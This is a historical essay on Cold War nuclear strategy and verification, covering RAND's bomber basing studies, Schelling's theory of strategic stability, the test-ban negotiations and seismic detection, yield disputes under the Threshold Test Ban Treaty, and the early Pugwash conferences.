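Wohlstetter's team found that the obvious remedies, which were more bases, more fighters to defend them and shelters for the aircraft, helped against a modest attack. But the Soviet Union could respond to more bases with more bombs, and to stronger shelters with bigger bombs. The team did not reliably know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, so it preferred measures that would still work if its estimate was wrong. These were mostly ways to reduce the chance that bombers would be at a base when it was attacked. A bomber might spend only two or three hours at a refuelling stop near the Soviet Union, and if there were enough stops,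 Soviet planners would not know which ones were occupied.

One serious argument for overseas bases remained, which was that bombers stationed close to the enemy could strike more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered a case in which an overseas force flew more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. R-266 countered this argument by comparing forces on a fixed budget. An overseas force had to spend so much on supply, defence and bombers that would be lost on the ground that it could not afford enough aircraft to benefit from the higher strike rate. Even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, the home-based force destroyed targets faster.

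The team recommended operating from the United States and refuelling on the ground overseas, with tankers as a supplement. They also wanted evacuation to begin automatically when radar picked up an unusual number of unidentified aircraft, with the threshold low enough to trigger the drill two or three times a year.

By early 1954 the Air Force no longer planned to send all its B-47s overseas to fight. It expected some wings to fly from home and refuel abroad. RAND had briefed the Air Staff widely by then, so the study probably contributed to the change. But R-266 notes that heavy bombers already used a similar method, and that the growing Soviet stockpile was changing Air Force plans anyway. Strategic Air Command later relied more on tankers than the team had advised, and from 1957 it kept some B-47s on alert at overseas bases.

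In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, written the same year as R-266, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences they had just recommended would be useless against a ballistic missile, which would arrive with almost no warning. The problem they had identified lasted much longer than those defences were useful. They found it before the Soviet Union could exploit it, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to build long-range bombers. According to *Are you really in a race?*, it had only 30 M-4 jet bombers in 1956. The analysts had about ten years after Hiroshima to find the weakness, and would have had less time against a faster rival.

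Wohlstetter (1958) presented the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He complained that the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, had almost worn off and had produced only small increases in bombers and missiles. To deter an attack, a force would have to survive it, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. If four in five aircraft succeeded at each stage, only about a third would complete all five.

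### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling extended Wohlstetter's main question, whether American forces could survive, by asking what would happen if both sides worried about their own forces at the same time. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* records that he wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* for RAND in 1958 and that it became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks *he* is about to shoot, so either may fire in self-defence.

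Suppose two countries each have to choose between waiting and striking. The table gives invented losses for one of them.

| Our choice | Loss if the rival waits | Loss if the rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Strike, when the rival's forces are vulnerable | 10 | 60 |
| Strike, when the rival's forces are secure | 80 | 90 |

Both countries do best if both wait. Now let *q* be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting costs 100*q* on average. Striking vulnerable forces costs

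10(1 − *q*) + 60*q*,

which is less than the cost of waiting whenever *q* is above 20%. Striking secure forces costs

80(1 − *q*) + 90*q*,

which is less than the cost of waiting only if *q* is above about 89%. In the first case a country that wants peace would start a war on a one-in-four suspicion. In the second it would have to be nearly certain of an attack.

The suspicion can also feed on itself. Say that each side has a 5% chance of attacking by mistake, perhaps because of a false radar alarm. Each knows this about the other and becomes more ready to fire, adding 0.8 percentage points to its own chance of attacking for every point it fears from its rival. The chance on each side, *p*, then settles where

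*p* = 5% + 0.8*p*,

which gives 25%. That is above the 20% threshold for vulnerable forces, so a small risk of error has become a reason for war. If secure forces allow both sides to react more calmly, adding only 0.2 points for each point of fear, the chance settles at 6.25%, a long way below 89%. If each side adds a full point or more, there is no level at which the fear settles.

This is simpler than Schelling's own models, but it shows why he was interested in stability. The sum has the same form as the multiplier in Keynesian economics, by which an extra pound of spending raises national income by more than a pound. Schelling started out in the 1940s building models of national income and learning to test whether they would settle after a disturbance. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* traces his idea of strategic stability to this training.

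The theory implied that Americans would be safer if Soviet missiles were secure too, an awkward conclusion for the armed forces. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who says that most senior officers found such theories "odd". The theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces at all, and perhaps not defend its own cities even if it could, since a good defence would also neutralise Soviet retaliation.

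### The Geneva conference and the arms control books

The two blocs tried to negotiate about surprise attack before anyone had worked out this theory in detail. On 10 November 1958, experts from five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent such an attack. (A separate conference that summer had dealt with nuclear tests.) Wohlstetter advised the American delegation.

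The Western experts wanted to discuss technical questions, such as which preparations for an attack an inspector or a reconnaissance aircraft could observe. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss political measures too, such as reducing troops in Central Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist whom Adler quotes, says that the Westerners often expected to convince the other side by logical argument. They did not succeed. The conference broke up on 18 December without an agreement and never met again.

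Missing theory only partly explains this, because the two sides also disagreed about Germany and about inspection, and better concepts would not have settled either dispute. But the Western experts had come with methods of observation and no clear view of which forces they most wanted to limit. In 1959 Schelling pointed out that measures against surprise attack protect weapons before they protect people. An agreement that cut both arsenals but left the remaining missiles easier to destroy could therefore make war more likely.

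Over the next two years this idea became the core of arms control theory. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist whom Adler cites, credits strategists working from 1958 to 1960 with inventing the theory. That slightly oversimplifies the history, since two articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had already discussed stable deterrence in 1956, and historians still disagree about whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling first had the idea. If several people were reaching it independently, it might well have appeared without RAND, though perhaps later and with less quantitative analysis to support it.

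In the autumn of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. A revised and enlarged edition, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, edited by the mathematician Donald Brennan, came out as a book early the next year. Adler reports that the first 20,000 copies sold out, which was unprecedented for such a specialised work. The contributors disagreed widely. Schelling set out measures by which two rivals could stabilise their forces, while the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

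Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. They treated arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies, which could take the form of a treaty, an informal understanding, or restraint that each side expected the other to copy. They left open whether it would require fewer or more weapons of a given kind. By their reasoning, a country might make both sides safer by adding submarines that nobody could find, provided the submarines could not destroy the other side's missiles.

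The third book, Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*, came from London. Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, was more sceptical than the Americans about what technical methods could achieve. He thought political conflict caused arms races at least as much as arms races caused conflict, and he judged agreements by whether they improved security, regardless of their effect on the number of weapons.

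These writers all claimed that rivals can share an interest in stable forces. The United States and the Soviet Union could disagree about nearly everything else and still both prefer that neither side gain by striking first. An agreement on stable forces required only that each side understand its own danger and be able to check what the other was doing, whereas Baruch's plan had required the Soviet Union to trust an international authority and give up its bomb project.

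Adler calls the people who developed this claim an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whose knowledge governments draw on. He says it was really a coalition of factions. Some of its scientists still favoured disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Many members met at a joint Harvard-MIT seminar, and a good number later entered government. The ideas also reached Moscow, but more slowly.

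### War plans and the missile gap

Several historians doubt that this work had much effect on how the United States prepared to fight. The first integrated American war plan came into force in the year that Schelling and Halperin published their book. If the whole force was ready, the plan would send more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies in a single operation. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that American governments persistently used nuclear weapons to escape the limits that mutual vulnerability placed on them. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds the same tension in Schelling's work. He wanted stability but also wanted to use nuclear risk to coerce opponents, and the United States pursued both.

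RAND's analysts also helped spread a false alarm about Soviet missiles. In November 1957 a government panel first chaired by Rowan Gaither, who also chaired RAND's board, warned that the Soviet Union was moving ahead in long-range missiles. By the summer of 1958, according to *Are you really in a race?*, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. With that many it could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, which was the danger Wohlstetter had taught his colleagues to look for. Ellsberg recalled that nearly every department at RAND was obsessed with this danger. He and another young economist, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

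The Soviet Union did not have the large missile force that American analysts had feared. An intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg later wrote that only four Soviet missiles were operational, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. The Soviet Union could have built many more in the four years since its first successful test, but had chosen not to.

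The mistake came partly from RAND's method. The basing study had assessed what the Soviet Union could do, because nobody knew what it would do. This was sensible for deciding to give bombers more warning and keep them away from exposed bases, since those steps threatened nobody. It was much riskier for deciding how many missiles to build, because an opponent that sees a large new force has reason to build one too. Officials with a false picture of Soviet strength also had an incentive to keep believing it, because the Air Force wanted more missiles.

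*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the alarm brought intercontinental missiles forward by around five years. That estimate looks too high, because Eisenhower had already given the American programme top priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither report. The alarm probably did more to increase the number of missiles. The Kennedy administration sped up production early in 1961 and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, long after it knew that the gap was an illusion.

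The theorists' defenders can reply that the theorists influenced what the United States built and negotiated more than what it targeted. Schelling told Congress in 1969, in testimony that Adler quotes, that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing a weapon system and for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union. Schelling was not a neutral witness, and the Navy had its own reasons for wanting missile submarines. But even *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, which is critical of the concept, accepts that it arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the agreements of 1972. The theorists also had some effect on war plans. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, brought Hitch, Enthoven and others from RAND into the Pentagon, and in 1961 he ordered planners to give the President more options than a single massive attack. The revised plans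 still included enormous strikes on Soviet forces.

The Gaither panel's study contributed to fears of a missile gap, but it also helped turn Jerome Wiesner, the MIT engineer who directed its staff, towards arms control. He wrote afterwards that the work had convinced him the government could not protect the American people in a nuclear war, however much it spent on defence. He contributed to Brennan's book and became Kennedy's science adviser, and was one of the officials most interested in limiting missiles.

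### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The government had few people to work on such limits. In August 1958 it set up a Committee of Principals to coordinate arms control policy, but its members already ran other agencies. Adler lists them as the secretaries of State and Defense, the heads of the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the President's science adviser. A small disarmament office opened in the State Department in 1960. During that year's election campaign, Kennedy complained that fewer than a hundred people in the government worked on the subject.

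After Kennedy took office, his adviser John McCloy drafted a bill for a "United States Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security". Congress changed the name to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly because "disarmament" alone worried conservatives. Kennedy signed the act on 26 September 1961. The agency would carry out research, prepare negotiations and advise the President and the Secretary of State. Its director could not commit the country to reducing its forces without a treaty or further legislation.

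Kennedy chose William Foster, a Republican businessman and former defence official, as the first director. Foster had led the American delegation at the failed conference on surprise attack, and a year earlier he had helped direct the Gaither study.

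## Learning to detect nuclear tests, 1947 to 1996

Foster's new agency took over negotiations on a nuclear test ban that American, Soviet and British diplomats had begun three years earlier, in October 1958. The diplomats kept returning to the question of whether anyone could detect a secret test. The United States had begun learning to detect tests in 1947, when no other country had a nuclear bomb.

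### Catching the first Soviet test

A week after becoming one of the first members of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss asked James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, whether anyone had arranged to detect a Soviet test from a distance. Nobody had, according to Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, but he gave the work no money or priority.

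Doyle Northrup, who had been technical director of the Air Force's detection office, described what followed in an article he wrote with Rock for the CIA's classified journal. The office asked for $30 million for research and development in its first full budget year, and its superiors cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. A committee under Oppenheimer would approve only the collection of radioactive debris and some research on telling explosions from earthquakes. It saw little promise in listening for distant explosions.

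The office practised on American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. Aircraft carrying paper filters caught radioactive dust far from the explosions, and a private company, Tracerlab, learned to analyse it. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were flying regular sampling routes, and about 1,300 people supported them. The CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

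On 3 September 1949 a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave a reading of 85 counts a minute. The threshold for an alert had been 100 until 1 August, when the staff lowered it to 50. A second filter from the same plane gave 153, so the old threshold would probably have caught the debris too. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. Over the next two weeks crews flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 samples. Fission products decay at different rates, so chemists could work out the age of the debris from the proportions that remained. They dated the explosion to late August and found that the bomb had used plutonium. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

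Oppenheimer's committee had backed the right method, since the seismic and acoustic records showed nothing useful at the time. But another review panel had just recommended cutting the research budget, and the order to cut it went out by 16 September, while the laboratories were still analysing the debris. The Air Force got the order reversed.

This expertise was ready just in time to detect the first Soviet test, two years after Eisenhower's order and only months after the flights became routine. It developed quickly because wartime scientists had already worked on detecting foreign atomic programmes and the United States could practise on its own explosions. It also helped that the Air Force did not wait for intelligence analysts to call a Soviet test likely. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, notes that Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test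 secret and were probably stunned by Truman's announcement. Without the flights, American officials might have kept planning as if the United States still had a nuclear monopoly.

### Rainier and the underground problem

Filters can detect a test only if its debris gets into the air. In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and public demands for a test ban grew. Fallout also delayed testing, because the people who ran the tests sometimes had to wait up to three weeks for a safe wind, and they began to work on testing underground. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and all the radioactive material stayed in the rock. An outside observer could detect a test like this only by its seismic waves.

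The fastest seismic waves are P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first P wave should move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the first movement should be upwards at some and downwards at others. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only method of telling explosions from earthquakes that experts on both sides accepted.

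One clear downward first movement was enough to identify an earthquake, but upward movements did not prove an explosion, because there might have been no station in the places where the ground moved down first. The test also failed when the signal was weak, because a small wave emerges gradually from the constant background vibration of the ground, and often nobody can tell which way the trace moved first.

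Small earthquakes are also very common. About ten a day worldwide produce waves as large as Rainier's, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After scientists objected, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. That record showed many other signals of similar size on the same day, so an analyst who did not already know the time of the explosion would have had trouble picking it out.

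### The Conference of Experts

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists study how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed. Soviet officials thought a treaty would follow once the scientists had settled the details, while the Americans thought the scientists were finding out whether a treaty was possible.

Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva on 1 July. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the press that he did not expect his scientists to need political guidance, and he sent only junior diplomats to observe. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and in the sea. For underground tests, they had data from only one explosion, Rainier, and they had three different ideas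 of how large a detection network should be.

| Proposal | Control posts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Spacing suited to hearing explosions in the air, with existing seismic stations for underground tests |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170, each with about ten seismographs | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

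The American figure came from two young physicists, who presented it as a report, not a formal proposal. The conference adopted a system based on the British plan, which William Penney had put forward, and ended on 21 August. The control posts would leave between 20 events a year (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The experts could not agree on who would decide when to send them. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case separately, with every member holding a veto.

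### New data and the big hole

The United States fired more underground tests in Nevada that October. On 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator told Tsarapkin that the results had undermined the Geneva estimates. An explosion of a given size seemed to produce a weaker signal than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would resemble it. The network they had recommended would reliably identify events only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5.

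Carl Romney, the Air Force's leading seismologist, told Congress that the world had between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton test, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales say the true figure for those two countries turned out to be about zero. Romney had assumed some 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, against a modern count of about 7,500. He had also underestimated both the network and the strength of the signals, so all his errors made his estimate too high. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because some of the later improvement came from methods nobody had tried in 1959.

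Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, had been working at Edward Teller's suggestion on how a country might hide a test. A normal underground explosion crushes the rock around it. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could make the signal up to 300 times weaker, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

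A White House panel led by Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of about ten more likely. Small explosions in cavities later confirmed the principle but not the figure of 300. A suitable cavity also proved difficult to build. In 1962 the United States planned one for a test of only 100 tons, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to dig the cavity. But in 1959 nobody could rule the idea out, and Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

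The experts met again in Geneva in November and December 1959, as Technical Working Group 2. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the meetings from the verbatim records and finds that every scientist took his own country's side on every disputed point. They argued over whether an American seismograph met the 1958 specifications, and whether to count stations between about 1,000 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where layers in the Earth weaken P waves. Soviet scientists left out most of these stations, which raised the average magnitude. The American statistician John Tukey told them that his profession would look at them in a very peculiar way.

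Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic event, in which one unit means waves ten times as large. With *Y* for the yield in kilotons, the two delegations fitted different lines to the new data:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton test had a magnitude of 3.65 for the Americans and 4.2 for the Soviets. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least that large, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

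Seismologists later settled on a magnitude of about 3.92 for a 1-kiloton test in Nevada. The American estimate had been about 0.27 too low and the Soviet estimate about 0.28 too high, as far as the different magnitude scales can be compared. Each side had little data and interpreted it in the way that suited its government.

Barth does not think the scientists were simply following orders. The American scientists' instructions were to update the estimates, not to look for disagreements, and he finds no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. More data eventually narrowed the gap between 3.65 and 4.2, but in 1959 there had been too few explosions to stop reasonable people from believing what they preferred.

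### Vela Uniform

Seismology was then a small field, practised at only a few dozen institutions worldwide. Most kept their own paper records, which outsiders rarely saw. American funding for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year.

Berkner's panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, and another $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency took up the work as Project Vela, which included Vela Uniform for underground tests. Richards and Zavales report that the government provided the money recommended for seismology. Barth puts the increase in seismology's research funding at more than thirtyfold.

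Some of the money paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. Every station used the same instruments and recording format, so seismologists could at last compare signals from different continents directly. The team installed the first set in 1961 and had 52 in place a year later, and the network grew to about 125 stations. *Seismograph Diplomacy* says that the United States presented the network to host countries as a contribution to basic science and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. The paper is right about the motive, but the network did contribute to basic science, because its records helped geologists establish that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

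By the summer of 1962, Vela's researchers had found that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes than the negotiators had assumed. Earlier estimates were extrapolated from records from 1932 and 1936. Better data lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise.

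Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton nuclear device in a salt bed in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Sweden and Japan detected it, but analysts calculated its depth as about 130 kilometres when it was actually about 350 metres. Nobody can drill to 130 kilometres, so under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the explosion would have counted as an earthquake.

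The most useful discovery was that underground explosions produce surface waves, which spread along the ground, much less efficiently than shallow earthquakes do. Seismologists can therefore compare an event's P-wave and surface-wave magnitudes to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. On average, the surface waves from an earthquake are more than six times as large as those from an explosion with equal P waves. An 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965 had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same P waves would have measured about 6.1.

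James Brune and his colleagues published an early version of this finding, based on more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, on 1 June 1963. The final talks on a test ban opened in Moscow six weeks later, too soon for the paper to affect them. By the end of the decade, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. About 90% of events above magnitude 4.5 were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests, and seismologists could identify the rest by comparing magnitudes.

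### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 American officials still thought they needed to visit the sites of some suspicious events. They had asked for about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union in 1960 and for eight to ten by the end of 1962. Khrushchev offered two or three and regarded even these as openings for spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what this history means for monitoring AI computing, gives the final Soviet offer as three inspections and the final American request as seven. Richards and Zavales report the same two numbers in a parallel dispute over how many sealed automatic seismographs to place on Soviet soil, an idea that Soviet and American scientists had worked out at a Pugwash conference.

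Daley argues that each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, not a result from seismology. A small calculation supports him. Vela's data suggested that 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. The calculation assumes twelve such events, and inspectors who choose among them at random and always recognise a nuclear test when they visit one. If one of the twelve is a secret test, three inspections have a 25% chance of finding it and seven have a 58% chance. If two are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are 45% and 85%.

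Seismologists could supply the figure of twelve, and with more research they could reduce it. They had no special knowledge of whether a one-in-four chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or how much a few undetected tests would matter if that chance did not deter him. Kennedy's officials also had to consider the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. At hearings in March 1963, Romney said decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Teller had already told a group of Republicans that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to a ban without policing.

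*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the omission of underground tests from the eventual treaty to the failure to agree on the number of inspections. The talks certainly stalled on that question. But Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on a number, so a treaty with a compromise of five inspections might still have failed there.

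On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a moratorium on underground ones. In Moscow, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, tried once more to get a complete ban. The only seismologist in his delegation, Frank Press, asked to meet his Soviet colleagues and was told they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. The delegations then turned to the partial ban and finished the text in ten days. It provided for no inspections, control posts or international organisation, because each country could watch for tests in those three environments with its own equipment.

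The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among other things, an extensive programme of underground testing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, since the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

The slow progress of seismology only partly explains why a complete test ban took until 1996. Seismologists' early pessimism gave opponents of a ban a strong argument, which better evidence in 1963 would have weakened. But seismologists had solved most of the detection problem by about 1970, and governments then took more than twenty-five years to agree on a complete ban. The leaders who wanted one had already settled for a partial ban in 1963.

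### One explosion, two magnitudes

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries began to abide by it in 1976, before it was ratified, and intended to verify compliance from a distance, mainly by seismic P waves. Any explosion of that size was easy to detect and identify, but its yield was hard to measure.

The American test site in Nevada lies above unusually hot rock, which absorbs seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies above older and cooler rock, which lets them through. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain, geological differences like these give the same explosion a larger magnitude at the Soviet site than in Nevada. The constants that the American government used were secret, but Richards and Zavales quote two published formulas:

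Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Balapan, the main part of the Semipalatinsk site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of

3.92 + 0.81 × 2.18 = 5.68.

Suppose that the same explosion in Kazakhstan measures 0.35 higher, at 6.03. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that reading gets

log *Y* = (6.03 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.61,

which is a yield of about 406 kilotons, or 2.7 times the true one. The Balapan formula implies a slightly larger difference at this yield, 0.40, and the error then comes to a factor of 3.1. A test exactly at the legal limit looks like a violation by a factor of about three.

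Because of the same difference, the Soviet Union unknowingly offered in 1960 to accept a much tighter limit on underground tests than the United States would have faced. Both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. On the later formulas, that limit would have allowed about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk.

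American seismologists knew about the problem by the mid-1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for the 80-kiloton test in Alaska. Yet in 1976 the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting. To avoid underestimating a Soviet test, they chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. With a true difference of 0.35 in magnitude, half the correction would still make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 250 kilotons.

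From 1981 to 1990 the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine find that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

Officials also misused the random error. They described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore actually be 300. But a country that cheated could not count on the error to hide it, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in forty of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring over 600. Combining P waves with two other kinds of wave would have reduced the factor from 2 to about 1.5.

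Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed testing. The article openly criticizes the Reagan and Bush administrations, but its technical argument does not depend on its politics. Soviet scientists could have supplied the yields of past tests to calibrate the method. The treaty provided for this exchange after ratification, but the United States kept putting off ratification.

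### The Joint Verification Experiment and the 1996 network

The Reagan administration preferred to measure tests on site. In its method, CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

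In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each allowed the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. American cables at the Nevada test reportedly measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150, though American officials insisted the yield was below it. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons, which matched the planned yield. TASS was hardly impartial, but the episode made it difficult to keep treating every reading above 150 kilotons as evidence of cheating.

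The visits also accustomed both weapons establishments to having foreign scientists at their most secret sites. The governments finished new verification rules for the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously in September 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the effort to negotiate these rules was partly a way to avoid a complete ban, because a cable beside a declared test cannot detect a secret one. A senior Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration said in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage.

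The politics of testing then changed quickly. After two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, a protest movement in Kazakhstan helped close the Semipalatinsk site. Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in October 1991, France paused its tests the next spring, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. None of these decisions depended on a discovery in seismology. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. The negotiators could draw on three decades of monitoring experience, and they finished the text in 1996.

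The treaty's International Monitoring System is designed to have 170 seismic stations, the same number as a 1960 version of Penney's network. Fifty main stations send data continuously to an international centre, and the other 120 supply records of particular events on request. Separate networks detect sound in the air and the sea and sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales expected the fifty main stations alone to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, considerably better than planners in 1960 had expected from all 170 stations in their network.

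The treaty also allows on-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on. Inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, and the US Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999.

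## Pugwash, the spread of arms control ideas and the 1972 ABM Treaty

The seismologists who argued in Geneva spoke for their governments, but from 1957 scientists from both blocs also met privately. Diplomats call such meetings unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy because the participants do not formally represent their states. Organisers of today's expert dialogues on AI often take these Cold War meetings as a model. Some historians think the meetings helped persuade the Soviet Union to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. If they are right, this is one of the best examples after 1945 of self-organised experts changing what a rival government wanted.

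### The manifesto and the first conference

In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that warned of the danger of hydrogen bombs and urged governments to settle disputes peacefully. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died that April. The other signatories included Frédéric Joliot, who had refused to join Szilard's secrecy scheme in 1939, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before it finished the bomb. As *Pugwash Conferences* recounts, the signatories called on scientists of all political persuasions to meet and discuss the threat.

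Russell planned a meeting in New Delhi for December 1956, but the Suez crisis prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born steel and railway magnate, had already offered to pay for a conference. His one condition, according to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*, was that the scientists meet in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Russell then accepted the offer. He did not attend, but McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* records that he sent a message for the guests to hear.

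About twenty-two people came in July 1957. Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957) lists twenty of them, from ten countries. Six were American, three were Soviet and one, the physicist Chou Pei Yuan, was Chinese. The Americans included Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who later ran a smaller series of talks with Soviet scientists. Szilard attended but did not sign. Eaton's hostess, whom he later married, wrote to her father that "we have met the Soviets and they are ours," in a letter now published as *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference* (Eaton, 1957).

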